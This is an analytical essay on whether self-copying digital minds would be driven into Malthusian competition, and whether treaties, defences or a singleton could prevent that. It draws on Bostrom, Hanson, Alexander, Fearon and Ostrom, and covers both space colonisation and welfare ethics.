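Even if the chance of defection in a line of colonies approaches zero, defection will eventually occur unless that chance falls quickly enough. Suppose the chance is one in 100 in the first generation, one in 101 in the second, and so on. Defection is then more likely than not within 100 generations, and certain over unlimited time. If the chance instead starts at one in 100 and halves each generation, the line has about a 2% chance of ever defecting.

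The risk also depends on the number of colonies. If each colony founds two more, the number of new colonies doubles every generation, so halving the chance of defection per colony each generation only keeps the expected number of defections constant at one per hundred generations. The checks would have to improve faster than the colonies multiplied, because a single free-copying colony could be enough to restart the competition if nobody nearby could stop it. Bostrom answered that a singleton could postpone large-scale colonisation until it had the technology to ensure its own stability. A country competing with others for the same stars would risk losing them if it waited.

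## Could partial agreements or strong defences do the job instead?

Restrained lineages might manage without a singleton if they could sign a treaty that covered enough of their rivals, or build defences that their rivals lacked the resources to break. Assadi considers both as ways to avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well, because the definition depends only on what people would have chosen. The term excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied, and competition that somebody set up on purpose, such as a market. Free copying would count if most lineages preferred a limit but had no way to impose one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes the related point that society could collectively fail to act on a moral view even if nearly everyone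 held it.

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. Strong multilateral coordination would let separate powers give up those practices together. A strong defensive advantage, meaning that holding resources is much easier than seizing them, would let a group ignore what its rivals do.

Assadi uses these conditions to calculate a minimum probability. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are absent, its probability is at least:

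P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi gives no figures. If, purely as an illustration, the three probabilities were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, their product would be 0.15, so someone with these beliefs should think an evolutionary future at least 15% likely. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might choose not to ban anything. For the minimum to fall below 1%, someone would have to be nearly 80% confident of each condition, given that the ones before it had failed.

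The probabilities have to be conditional because the conditions share causes. If no world government forms because states can't verify each other's promises, treaties will probably fail too. Raising the middle number from 0.5 to 0.8 for this reason raises the minimum to 24%. But strong defences might be why no state has conquered the rest, which would make the last number smaller. The calculation covers every kind of competition, so it isn't an estimate of the chance that restraint in copying fails.

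### Why bargains fail

Much of Assadi's discussion of coordination draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. For example, two states dispute territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war, whoever won. If both believe that the first state has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain 50 from fighting and its rival expects to gain 30. Any peaceful split that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

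Hidden information can make such a deal impossible. Suppose the first state thinks its chance of winning is 80%, and its rival thinks its own chance is 60%. If each would lose 10 by fighting over a prize worth 100, they expect to gain 70 and 50, and no division of the prize can give both that much. Lineages negotiating a limit on copying could get stuck in the same way if each privately expected to do very well without one.

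Sharing the information may be dangerous. If the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike, it might help an enemy find them. Assadi suggests that zero-knowledge proofs could help. These are cryptographic methods for proving a statement without revealing anything else. A lineage might use one to prove that it runs fewer than a million copies without disclosing what the copies work on. Its rivals would still need to know that the proof covered all its hardware.

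Even two sides with the same information may not trust each other to keep a deal. A state that gains 60% of a disputed territory becomes stronger and can demand the rest next year, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries signing environmental treaties deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break the rules.

Fast copying would make deposits less effective. Suppose a lineage has 100 units of resources, deposits half, and earns 5% a year on the total if it complies. If it cheats, it can double the other half every year. If inspectors catch it after one year and take the deposit, it has 100 left, slightly less than the 105 it would have had by complying. If they catch it after two years, it has 200 left instead of about 110. In this example, the deposit deters cheating only if inspectors can catch it within about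 a year.

Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement automatically. Each side would then have to trust a machine that the other had helped to design. Assadi illustrates the risk with the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious code in a program that looks harmless. In 2015 they had to write software for a nuclear disarmament treaty. The software would compare an object with a reference measurement and report whether the object was a weapon. The winning program secretly changed how much data it compared, so an object containing very little fissile material could pass as a weapon. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. A program that counted copies of digital minds would offer a similar opportunity to cheat.

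Some writers expect advanced AIs to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi is not convinced, because an AI built like today's systems might find its own neural network as hard to read or modify as we find our brains. Future technology could also make deception easier.

Greater wealth might make deals easier, since people who already have plenty usually gain less from taking more. But this applies mainly to lineages with limited wants, not to power-maximising ones, which may refuse any deal that slows their growth.

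### How complete an agreement must be

If a treaty covered 99.9% of the world's computing capacity and held it constant, while the other 0.1% doubled every year, the uncovered capacity would match the covered capacity in about ten years.

The outsiders can double only if they can get more hardware and energy. If treaty members own all the chip factories and power stations and refuse to sell to them, the outsiders can't grow. If the outsiders have some resources of their own, they can grow until those are fully used. For instance, a group that uses a tenth of its energy supply can expand tenfold in a little over three years, then must stop at about 1% of the members' capacity. A small group with its own mines, factories and plenty of unused energy would be more dangerous than a much larger one that had to import its chips.

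Members would be tempted to sell, though. Suppose hardware that costs 100 earns 20 a year when a free-copying lineage runs a copy on it, while a restrained lineage's other investments earn 5%. An outsider could pay a member 200 for the hardware and still make 10% a year. The member would double its money immediately, but all the members would share the harm from a stronger rival. Hardin's herdsman has the same incentive to add another animal.

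Existing international bodies rely heavily on controlling access to things that countries want. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries develop civilian nuclear power but withholds this help from any it finds trying to build nuclear weapons in violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar offer would have little effect on a lineage that could already make everything it needed.

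Force may not work against a determined outsider either. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Assadi suggests that a coalition with only 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over the other 95% if it had nuclear weapons. Good defences could therefore protect a free-copying lineage from the treaty's enforcers, as well as a restrained lineage from its rivals.

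An agreement can survive some cheating if its members respond in time. If the cheats hold 1% of capacity when inspectors first notice them, they need between six and seven more doublings to match everyone else. This gives the members more than six years to respond if the cheats' capacity doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every month.

### Commons that users govern themselves

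Hardin believed that the state had to save a commons, either by managing it directly or by dividing it into private property and enforcing the owners' rights. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users often find other solutions. Assadi describes one of her cases, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey.

In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya agreed to limit the number of licences. They divided the fishing area into numbered locations, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. Each licensed fisher drew a starting location by lot and moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have protected common land for centuries without relying on the state, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines have shared scarce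 water.

Alanya's system worked partly because it had few users, clear boundaries and easy monitoring. Digital minds could meet the first condition if each lineage negotiated as one party, since a million copies could share one representative. But if copies disagreed with their lineage and demanded their own representatives, the number of parties could grow much faster than the number of fishers in Alanya could.

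Boundaries would be harder to maintain for digital minds than for fishing spots, because a mind can move to a computer in another country as soon as someone transmits its file. Hardware is easier to assign to a place and an owner, so an agreement about data centres would have clearer boundaries than one about minds.

Monitoring is probably the weakest point. A fisher who finds another boat in his assigned spot knows at once that someone has broken the rules. An inspector outside a data centre can measure how much electricity it uses but can't tell from that whether it is running one large mind, a thousand small ones or a weather forecast.

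Mistakes would also do more damage. If a fisher takes someone else's spot for a season, the others lose some fish and can punish him next year, but a lineage that doubled unnoticed every month would be thousands of times larger after a year. Assadi cites the international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a success for coordination without a world government. That comparison is weaker because a CFC factory that broke the rules couldn't copy itself.

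### Agreements enforced by AI

An AI might enforce an agreement more quickly and consistently than the parties could. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which draws on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a dominant power could preserve a constitution indefinitely. Engineers would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The government would then either let this AGI run the country or design all its military and police AIs to obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases.

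The government could guard against drifting goals by reloading the original AGI from a backup to check the AIs that had kept learning. Forethought compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask what they meant.

Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would need proof that every military and law-enforcement AI and robot in both countries would uphold it. Forethought thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to understand an AGI's neural network well enough. *Convergence and Compromise* also predicts that superintelligent AIs will make contracts "iron-clad".

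This proposal addresses the problem of binding copies that nobody has made yet. An AI that controls the police can make a lineage's successors keep the promises of restraint that its present members make on their behalf. But the proposal relies on verification when cheating would be most valuable. A country could hide one factory for disloyal robots and wait until its rival had handed over its own army to the treaty's AI. The treaty would also apply only to its signatories, so outsiders with their own hardware and energy could still outgrow them.

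The parties may not need a permanent treaty at the start. Forethought describes how rulers secure for ten years could use that time to find ways to stay in power for another twenty, and then another forty. Lineages could extend a temporary agreement in the same way, if they renewed it each time before outsiders or cheats grew too strong. The chance to extend an early, imperfect agreement makes it more valuable than its first term alone.

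### Living with faster-growing rivals

A group with strong enough defences would not need to persuade anyone. Assadi gives the example of hunter-gatherers on remote islands, such as the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the major continents, but distance protected those on the most isolated islands as well as a strong army would have. That protection ended when other people developed the ships and navigation to reach them.

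How long defences last depends on why a rival would attack. Suppose a restrained lineage has wealth of 1 and spends 0.1 on defences, and an attacker would have to spend 100 times that, or 10, to overcome them. A rival that only wants to get richer will leave the lineage alone, because it would gain at most 1. But a rival that hates the lineage's way of life might accept the loss. If it can spend a tenth of its wealth on the war, it needs to be 100 times as rich as the lineage. If the two start with equal wealth and the rival's doubles every year while the lineage's stays the same, the rival would get there in less than seven years.

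If all resources already have well-defended owners, a rival will find it much harder to become 100 times richer. Strong defences are therefore most reliable after rapid growth has ended. A lineage that postponed its restraint, as strategy-stealing requires, would have to keep copying until then.

As the microbial experiments suggested, defences don't protect a lineage's wages if it sells its work in the same market as lineages that copy freely. To ignore those rivals completely, it would have to produce everything it needed itself or live on income from assets whose price they couldn't lower.

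### The race for unclaimed space

No defence of existing property can stop a rival from claiming what nobody owns. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what might happen if many groups competed to settle the stars without any agreement about who could take what. In the model, small craft called seeds travel between "oases", such as stars. A seed that lands at an empty oasis builds a colony, which gathers resources and launches seeds of its own. The number of new colonies that an old one can expect, when the oases ahead are empty, is:

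G = R / (C × A)

R stands for the resources the colony can use to launch seeds, C for the resources each seed requires, and A for the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Waiting longer increases R but delays the next generation. Making seeds faster or tougher increases C.

At the very front of the expansion, selection favours whatever gives the highest average speed while keeping G at 1, so that each colony has one surviving successor on average. It does not favour colonies with many descendants, because if G were higher, some colonists could get ahead by leaving earlier with fewer seeds.

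For example, suppose a colony's resources double every ten years and it can launch 1,000 seeds after a century. If one seed in 100 survives, the colony founds ten others. A colony that launched after 67 years could send only about 100 seeds, but on average one would still survive. If each journey takes a century, the early launcher's descendants move on every 167 years instead of every 200. After ten journeys they are 330 years ahead, so they reach the empty oases first, even though they have fewer colonies.

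Tough seeds are also extremely valuable at the front. Hanson calculates that a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. If the danger is constant along the route, doubling a seed's toughness raises its chance of survival from one in a trillion to the square root of that, one in a million.

A colony that stopped to enjoy its oasis, or held back some of its seeds on principle, would fall behind. Over many generations, the colonists at the front would come to value whatever kept them there. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Few colonists would stay behind to build lasting civilisations, and most who fell behind would hurry to catch up.

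The fastest colonists would ignore resources that took too long to exploit, and Hanson acknowledges that slower waves of settlers could follow and use them. A restrained lineage might be able to live on these leftovers if nobody else in the slower waves was in more of a hurry. But it would have to compete with those settlers too, so its willingness to wait for resources wouldn't by itself let it hold back on copying.

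The model depends heavily on property rights being unenforceable. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first at an oasis owns it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against seeds travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also leaves out the cost of defending an oasis and says that later work should consider coordination between colonies. A decade later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the mix of greedy and careful settlers would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during "a crucial era".

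Settling space in long jumps would give selection much less time to work. According to *Space races*, Hanson's settlers travel short distances and so go through many generations, whereas settlers who travelled long distances would need only a few. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme version, in which a single solar system sends a probe to every reachable galaxy, and each probe makes copies that settle the stars there. If settlers crossed our galaxy, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in steps of 100 light years, they would need about 1,000 generations. A type of settler that multiplied 1% faster per generation would gain about 21,000-fold on its rivals in that time, but only 2% over two generations.

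With direct settlement, however, the competition takes place at launch. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and every other galaxy. A group that controlled 0.1% of the Sun's output could collect an hour's worth in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A treaty on Earth could hold for years despite such a small outsider, but a treaty in space might fail if its members overlooked one for six weeks.

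Hanson's model gives one reason to think there may be time for an agreement. Under some conditions, seeds that leave while the home economy is still growing quickly do worse than those that wait, so selection might favour colonists who stay in the solar system until growth slows. But this result concerns settlers trying to keep up with an expanding wave. A group that mainly feared losing the stars to a neighbour might launch as soon as it could.

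### Whether defence wins in space

If settlers can easily defend what they claim, the first division of space could last almost forever. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagined a war between two civilisations of similar strength, one in the Milky Way and the other in Andromeda, about 2.5 million light years away. Each has the resources of its entire galaxy and all the technology that known physics allows.

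An attacker could fire enormous lasers, whose beams would arrive without warning because nothing travels faster than light. But the attacker would see its targets where they were 2.5 million years earlier, and the beams would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could hit stars, whose movements are predictable, but would usually miss small habitats that changed course at random.

Fast projectiles could adjust their aim on the way, but they travel more slowly than light, so the defender might see them coming. A projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light would arrive more than 250,000 years after the light from its launch. A small push far from the target would send it into empty space, so the defender wouldn't have to destroy it. Invasion ships would be even easier to spot, because they would have to slow down with their engines pointing towards the defender.

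Millidge concludes that an attacker would spend far more on such a war than it could gain from winning. The exceptions are attackers with ideological motives and defenders that are young or unprepared. In a video for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin inferred that each galaxy would probably belong to whoever settled it first. Even a mind that wanted only paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by invading another.

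An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, accepts that defence probably wins but disputes much of the physics. Laser beams spread out, so hitting a small target in another galaxy would require a far wider array than Millidge supposed. Black holes, which Millidge suggested as shields, can focus light on whatever is behind them. The most important objection for restrained lineages is that the two sides in the example are equally strong. Years of slower growth would leave a restrained lineage weaker than its rivals, so the result may not apply to it.

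Attackers could have the advantage near Earth. Goodman, in *Offensive Dominance in Space*, argues that present advances in weapons, transport and the tracking of objects favour attackers in space. The targets there are near Earth, so an attacker doesn't have to aim at positions millions of years out of date. Attack might therefore be easiest while rivals still share one solar system and are deciding who gets the rest of space.

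Writers disagree about whether settled space would be peaceful. In a Nautilus article, Phil Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that settling space could increase the risk of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this Hobbesian picture largely flawed. If Torres is right, restrained settlers could lose what they have already claimed as well as their share of new claims.

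If defence wins, the initial division of space becomes much more important. Forethought notes that "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. Strong defences might save restrained lineages from having to bargain on Earth, but in space they would make it urgent to bargain before anyone launched, because a group that missed the first division might never get another chance.

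Some agreements could give both sides nearly everything they want. In an example from Forethought, a group with ordinary moral views gets the Milky Way, while a group that wants as much happiness as possible gets all the other reachable galaxies. A lineage that restrained its copying for its own comfort could accept a similar deal with lineages that copy freely, but the deal wouldn't satisfy a lineage that objected to crowding anywhere. Rivals might exploit that objection by threatening to create even more poor minds unless the lineage paid them.

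### Civilisations that never held back

Even if everyone descended from life on Earth agreed to a limit, they might eventually meet aliens who hadn't. Assadi, crediting Finnveden, notes that the problem of competition would return every time civilisations from different planets met. It isn't clear how likely such a meeting is, but Forethought estimates a roughly 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out.

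The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman, whom Hanson quotes, argued that aggressive alien civilisations would destroy themselves soon after inventing powerful enough weapons. Those that survived long enough to settle the galaxy would have learned to live peacefully, and might even have stopped their populations from growing. But Sagan and Newman recognised that this restraint would have to include every state and individual in a civilisation. A violent civilisation could also send out a few seeds before it destroyed itself.

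A civilisation that delayed settling space would lose little territory if its nearest rivals were far away. If two civilisations a billion light years apart expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light, they would meet halfway, after each had covered 500 million light years, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If one started a million years late, the meeting point would move only 500,000 light years closer to its home, which is 0.1% of the distance it would otherwise have covered. People on Earth could therefore negotiate for a very long time before anyone left.

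Permanently slower expansion would lose much more territory. If one civilisation travels at half the speed of the other, it covers only a third of the distance between them before they meet. A limit on copying doesn't have to slow expansion this much, because a restrained civilisation could send machines to claim and defend galaxies while keeping few minds there. It would then hold plenty of territory when it met its neighbours, but only a tiny share of the total population.

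Agreements would be difficult at such distances. Even between the Milky Way and Andromeda, an inspector would wait five million years for the answer to a question, long enough for free copiers to fill a galaxy many times over. A restrained civilisation would have to rely mainly on its defences. Assadi notes that over tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put separate groups of galaxies permanently beyond each other's reach. Until then, even a singleton that governed all life from Earth would be only one of several competing powers.

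## Would the outcome be bad, and would preventing it be worse?

Treaties, strong defences and world governments would all be expensive, so it matters how bad a world of free copying would be. Bostrom and Hanson both expect huge numbers of minds working hard for incomes near subsistence, but Bostrom fears this world while Hanson would mostly welcome it.

Bostrom argues that evolution's success so far, from single cells to people who write novels, is a poor reason to trust it, because our history would look like a success to us even if success were very rare. He calls such trust the Panglossian view. Suppose life dies out early on 99.9% of the planets where it begins. Everyone able to ask about it lives on one of the other planets and finds a long record of progress. They would find the same record if life nearly always succeeded, so they can't use it to work out which is true. Winning also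 doesn't prove merit. If a plague killed every mammal, the germ would be fitter than the mammals, but its victory wouldn't be good.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

In a scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads rent modules for arithmetic, language and decisions. An upload who insists on doing her own arithmetic may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but she gets less done than rivals who buy the service. Competition also pushes modules to become alike, because those that follow a common standard work together more easily. Eventually the economy might contain single modules and vast networks of modules, but no complete minds.

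Bostrom fears that such an economy could lead to a world with enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. He points out that most people value a company only for what it does for human beings, and close it without remorse when it stops being useful. They also see nothing wrong with deleting a piece of code. A network of modules could be far cleverer than any person and still matter no more morally than a company does, if nothing in it is conscious. Bostrom thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon, so he has no objection to machines as such.

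This would happen only if splitting minds into modules is efficient and the results are unconscious. Bostrom admits that modules may have to fit each other so closely that the best bundle is about as complex as a human mind. Nobody knows what consciousness requires, so a network that plans and keeps track of its own thinking might be conscious.

In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. They do dull, repetitive work without a break, to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Humans enjoy jokes, music and games because these tastes were useful to our ancestors. Bostrom sees no guarantee that the same tastes would be useful to an upload.

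### Whether play and art would survive as signals

Biologists explain some apparently useless displays as proof of hidden qualities. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of his tail, so peahens can use it to judge his health. Much human display may work the same way. This offers a little hope that wit and poetry, which are hard to fake, would survive competition if digital minds also had to prove hidden qualities to each other.

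Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt this. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. Advanced minds may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Lenders today rely more on bank statements than on a borrower's expensive watch, and an auditor might be able to inspect a digital mind directly. Copying would also spread the cost of an audit. If inspecting a contract lawyer costs 100,000 and she has 100,000 identical copies, the audit costs 1 per copy, whereas each copy would have to spend her own time writing poems to prove the same qualities.

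Bostrom's remaining reason is that a costly display may have no value in itself. Rival chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying huge amounts of their own wealth. Bostrom writes that future signals might resemble a nightingale's song, but might also be more like a toad's croak.

These are reasons to doubt that play would survive, but they don't prove that it would disappear. Play might also survive if it makes workers more productive, but competition would then set the amount of play by its effect on output, not by how much anyone enjoyed it.

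### How the workers would feel

Endless work might not be miserable for those who do it. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns readers not to project their own feelings onto the workers. Most of us would hate to work constantly and never see our families again, but a worker selected for the job might feel differently. He thinks the average mood of people at work today is a somewhat better guide.

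*Superintelligence 18*, another session of the reading group on Bostrom's book, adds that employers would probably choose people who like working, and that uploads would avoid some present causes of unhappiness, such as injury. It also says the answer may depend on whether happy workers produce more. Selection would favour contentment if it raised output by 1%, unless anxiety raised output by more, say 2%.

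Some digital minds could still suffer even if the typical worker were happy. Hanson warned that if pirates stole a single copy of an upload, they might secretly run millions of copies and torture them into working as slaves. If hardware were cheap, a few such criminals could hold more victims than there are humans alive today.

### Alexander's argument that nothing unprofitable would last

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was more certain than Bostrom that competition would destroy most of what we value. His 2014 Slate Star Codex essay *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* takes its title from Bostrom's description of a society without conscious minds as "a Disneyland with no children".

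Alexander argued that fierce competition, combined with the power to edit minds, must remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family, art and hobbies. A mind with some other advantage could keep them for a while, until it used up that advantage or rivals copied it. Minds might still formally have choices, but any choice except the most profitable one would ruin them.

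Suppose two versions of a contract lawyer each cost 50 a year to run. One works ten hours a day and earns 55. The other spends one of those hours playing the piano and earns 49.5, which doesn't cover her upkeep. If an employer could edit minds, he could take the best lawyer and remove her interest in music, instead of having to find an equally good lawyer who never wanted to play.

The result changes if playing the piano makes her other nine hours 12% more productive, because she then earns about 55.4. Alexander's argument therefore applies only to things that don't pay for themselves, and it isn't obvious which those are. Readers of his essay replied that competing minds would still have to make decisions with poor information, so hunches and feelings might remain useful. One suggested that a mind that didn't monitor itself might fail to notice something taking it over. These replies make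 it more likely that some kind of feeling or self-awareness would survive, but they give much less reason to think that playing the piano would.

A pianist who owned enough hardware could live on the rent and play all day, as long as her property was secure. Alexander assumed that such advantages run out, which is much more plausible for minds that live on wages. (The essay ends by imagining that patterns in a mindless economy might themselves evolve into living things, but Alexander warned readers that by then it had become "total crackpottery".)

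### Hanson's defence

Hanson argued in a 1994 essay that uploading would increase total wealth, meaning the market value of all property plus everyone's ability to earn, so nearly everyone could gain if ownership were spread widely enough. Copiers' wealth per copy might fall, but he did not think this was bad from their point of view. He reasoned that someone who makes many poor copies shows that she prefers them to a single rich one, just as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure.

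Caplan defended a similar view of the distant future on Econlib (2009). He wrote that our descendants would toil to feed hungry mouths because they cared much more about children than we do, not because anyone forced them, and that a descendant with unusual tastes could easily afford another kind of life. This last point holds for a mind with capital, but a copy that begins life in debt and earns 55 when her upkeep is 50 has hardly any choice, even if her original had plenty of choice.

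When copies of lawyers enter the market, existing lawyers' pay falls. According to a comment on Overcoming Bias, apparently by Hanson, this harm is not an externality (a cost to others that makes a market inefficient). If copying cuts the price of a lawyer from 90 to 55, each existing lawyer loses 35 and her client gains 35. People who couldn't afford a lawyer can now hire one, so the total gains exceed the losses. This is standard economics, but it treats a gain of 35 to a rich client as equal to a loss of 35 to a lawyer who is close to erasure.

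According to the same comment, it would be better if poor people were rich, but not if they had never existed, because on average their lives are good overall. A comment in *Superintelligence 18*, also apparently by Hanson, distinguishes poverty from slavery. It says that poor uploads would work long hours but need not feel pain, hunger or cold, and that their virtual surroundings could look luxurious to us. Another participant replied that luxuries would have to be removed if they distracted anyone from work.

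This usefully corrects images of Victorian slums, because hunger would serve no purpose in an upload. But Hanson is less reassuring in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Overcoming Bias), where he writes that once wages fell to subsistence, digital minds could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did.

### What a preference for one's own life proves

Much of Hanson's defence relies on the workers' own judgement of whether their lives are worth living. He expects selection to favour minds that value life even when it is hard, and we normally trust people to make that judgement.

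Selection weakens this evidence, as it does in Bostrom's example of the planets. Suppose lenders interview 10,000 people and pay to copy only the 50 who say they would be glad to live at subsistence. If a million copies of these people later say the same thing, we learn almost nothing new, because the lenders would never have copied anyone who disagreed. The original 50 answers are still some evidence, since some people do thrive on hard work. They would be much weaker evidence if someone had used drugs or torture to produce them. An editor might be able to make a worker want to go on living without making her enjoy it.

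A mind can also want to continue for reasons mostly unrelated to its own welfare, such as fear of erasure or loyalty to its lineage. But an outsider's disgust is poor evidence that a life is bad. Hanson, in a passage reproduced in *Superintelligence 18*, notes that foragers often despised the lives of farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. He compares people who reject a future of uploads to parents thinking of disowning a child, and says they should first study the child's life and listen to its criticisms of theirs. He allows that some may still reject their descendants afterwards, and doesn't say they would be wrong.

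A reader of Hanson's blog imagined a person who by nature wanted nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. The reader thought it would be wrong to forbid this, but was less sure that anyone should deliberately create such a person, and didn't want a future in which every mind had inherited the cleaner's values. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied on Overcoming Bias that the work is not slavery as long as the workers are free to develop their own culture. That answers the charge of slavery, but a world in which every mind lives like the cleaner can still be a poor one, even if that life is free and good for the cleaner.

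### Total and average welfare

Even if every worker's life were worth living, people could disagree about whether more such lives make the world better. Some might care about total welfare, the sum of every mind's welfare, and others about average welfare, which is that sum divided by the number of minds. Caplan thought that Hanson cared about the total and would therefore deny predicting doom.

Suppose an economy produces 1,000,000 a year and shares it equally among its minds, each of which needs 50 a year to keep running. A mind's welfare is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its income to a neutral income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. Life is worth living above the neutral income, and welfare is negative below it. The table compares a world where the neutral income is 20 with one where it is 60.

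| Number of minds | Income of each | Average welfare, neutral income 20 | Total | Average welfare, neutral income 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.9 | 3,900 | 2.8 | 2,800 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 16,100 | 0.5 | 5,100 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 0.9 | 18,300 | −0.2 | −3,600 |

Average welfare falls as the population grows, whether the neutral income is 20 or 60. Total welfare is highest near subsistence if the neutral income is 20, but negative at subsistence if it is 60. Greater total wealth does not guarantee a good outcome, because growth can also make a bad outcome worse. If free copying made the economy five times as large and kept every mind's income at 50, total welfare would be 91,600 with a neutral income of 20 and about −18,000 with a neutral income of 60.

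The total view and the average view both have consequences that many people dislike. The total view can favour a vast population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one whose lives are excellent, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. The average view implies that adding minds whose torture is slightly milder would improve a world of tortured minds.

The choice between the total and average views also affects one of Hanson's apparent replies in *Superintelligence 18*. When a participant proposed abundance for everyone, the reply was that this requires strict limits on population, and so means abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet exist. But a mind that nobody creates never experiences poverty. The reply works only if the absence of a good life makes the world worse, which is true on the total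 view but not on the average view.

Even the total view doesn't automatically support free copying. Competition produces the most profitable minds, but the same hardware might support much happier ones. Assadi makes a related point about "value erosion", Allan Dafoe's term for the danger that competition will permanently waste most of humanity's potential. He argues that what competition favours may be correlated with what is good, but that it would be strange to assume a perfect correlation. If the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one, a competitive future could be a catastrophe even if most lives in it were worth living.

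### Competition as a cure for cultural drift

In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives another reason to welcome Malthusian competition. He thinks competition between many cultures used to eliminate harmful changes in customs and values. Today one culture dominates most of the world and faces little pressure, so harmful changes accumulate, which he calls cultural drift.

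Hanson expects world population to fall within a few decades and innovation to pause for a long time. Within a few centuries, he expects small groups with large families, such as the Amish and Haredim, to replace today's dominant culture. Digital minds could prevent this by bringing back strong selection, but they would have to arrive within the remaining innovation, which Hanson estimates at about 70 years' worth. People would also have to let them copy themselves and choose their own ways of life, so strong limits on their reproduction would keep them from preventing the replacement. Hanson thought digital minds would probably arrive too late, but a reader pointed out that present AIs already resemble human intelligence in many ways.

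Another reader asked why life at subsistence in a well-adapted culture should be better than a comfortable life in a culture under less pressure. The answer, apparently from Hanson, was that we don't know how to stay only slightly maladapted, because drift keeps making us more so. This may be true, but it makes subsistence necessary for survival, not desirable in itself.

The danger may also be smaller than Hanson thinks. In *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum discussion, one participant doubted that fertility would fall far enough for the Amish and Mennonites to dominate within two centuries. Demographers disagree about whether inherited tendencies toward larger families will outweigh cultural change.

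It is also uncertain whether digital minds would cure cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson expects them to face much stronger selection, but also cheaper travel and communication and more crowding into cities, which push towards a single world culture. Selection can do little if there is only one culture to select from. He notes that the change to digital minds might add some variety if different groups managed it differently.

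Limits on copying might not have to end selection, because lineages can gain and lose shares of a population of fixed size. Suppose a government allows a million minds and each year transfers 5% of the places from the least successful lineages to the most successful. Failing cultures would still shrink, but a growing population wouldn't push wages down to subsistence. But if lineages had to bid for places, a copy that earned 90 a year and cost 50 to run could pay up to 40 for her place, which would put her back at subsistence. Someone would also have to define success, which would give them a lot of power.

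Hanson himself has looked for less painful ways to drive adaptation. In his October 2026 post *Directed Culture Trials*, he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless we find alternatives to mass death and fragmentation.

### What a ruthlessly competitive world might contain

One could take a view between Bostrom's fear of this outcome and Hanson's welcome of it. Even lineages with power-maximising values would have to design spacecraft, outwit rivals and solve new problems, so their world would contain a lot of intelligence. If every mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, that world would also contain a lot of consciousness. It could be varied too, because rivals would keep finding ways to exploit whichever strategy was most common.

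Other good things seem less secure. Lineages would cooperate where it benefited them, but kindness to minds too weak to return a favour usually brings no such benefit. Pleasure might survive if it were the best way to motivate a mind, or a mechanism that used fewer resources might replace it. Competition can separate things that go together today if it rewards only one of them. For example, sweetness was a good guide to nourishing food until companies began competing to sell sweet things, many of which have almost no nourishment.

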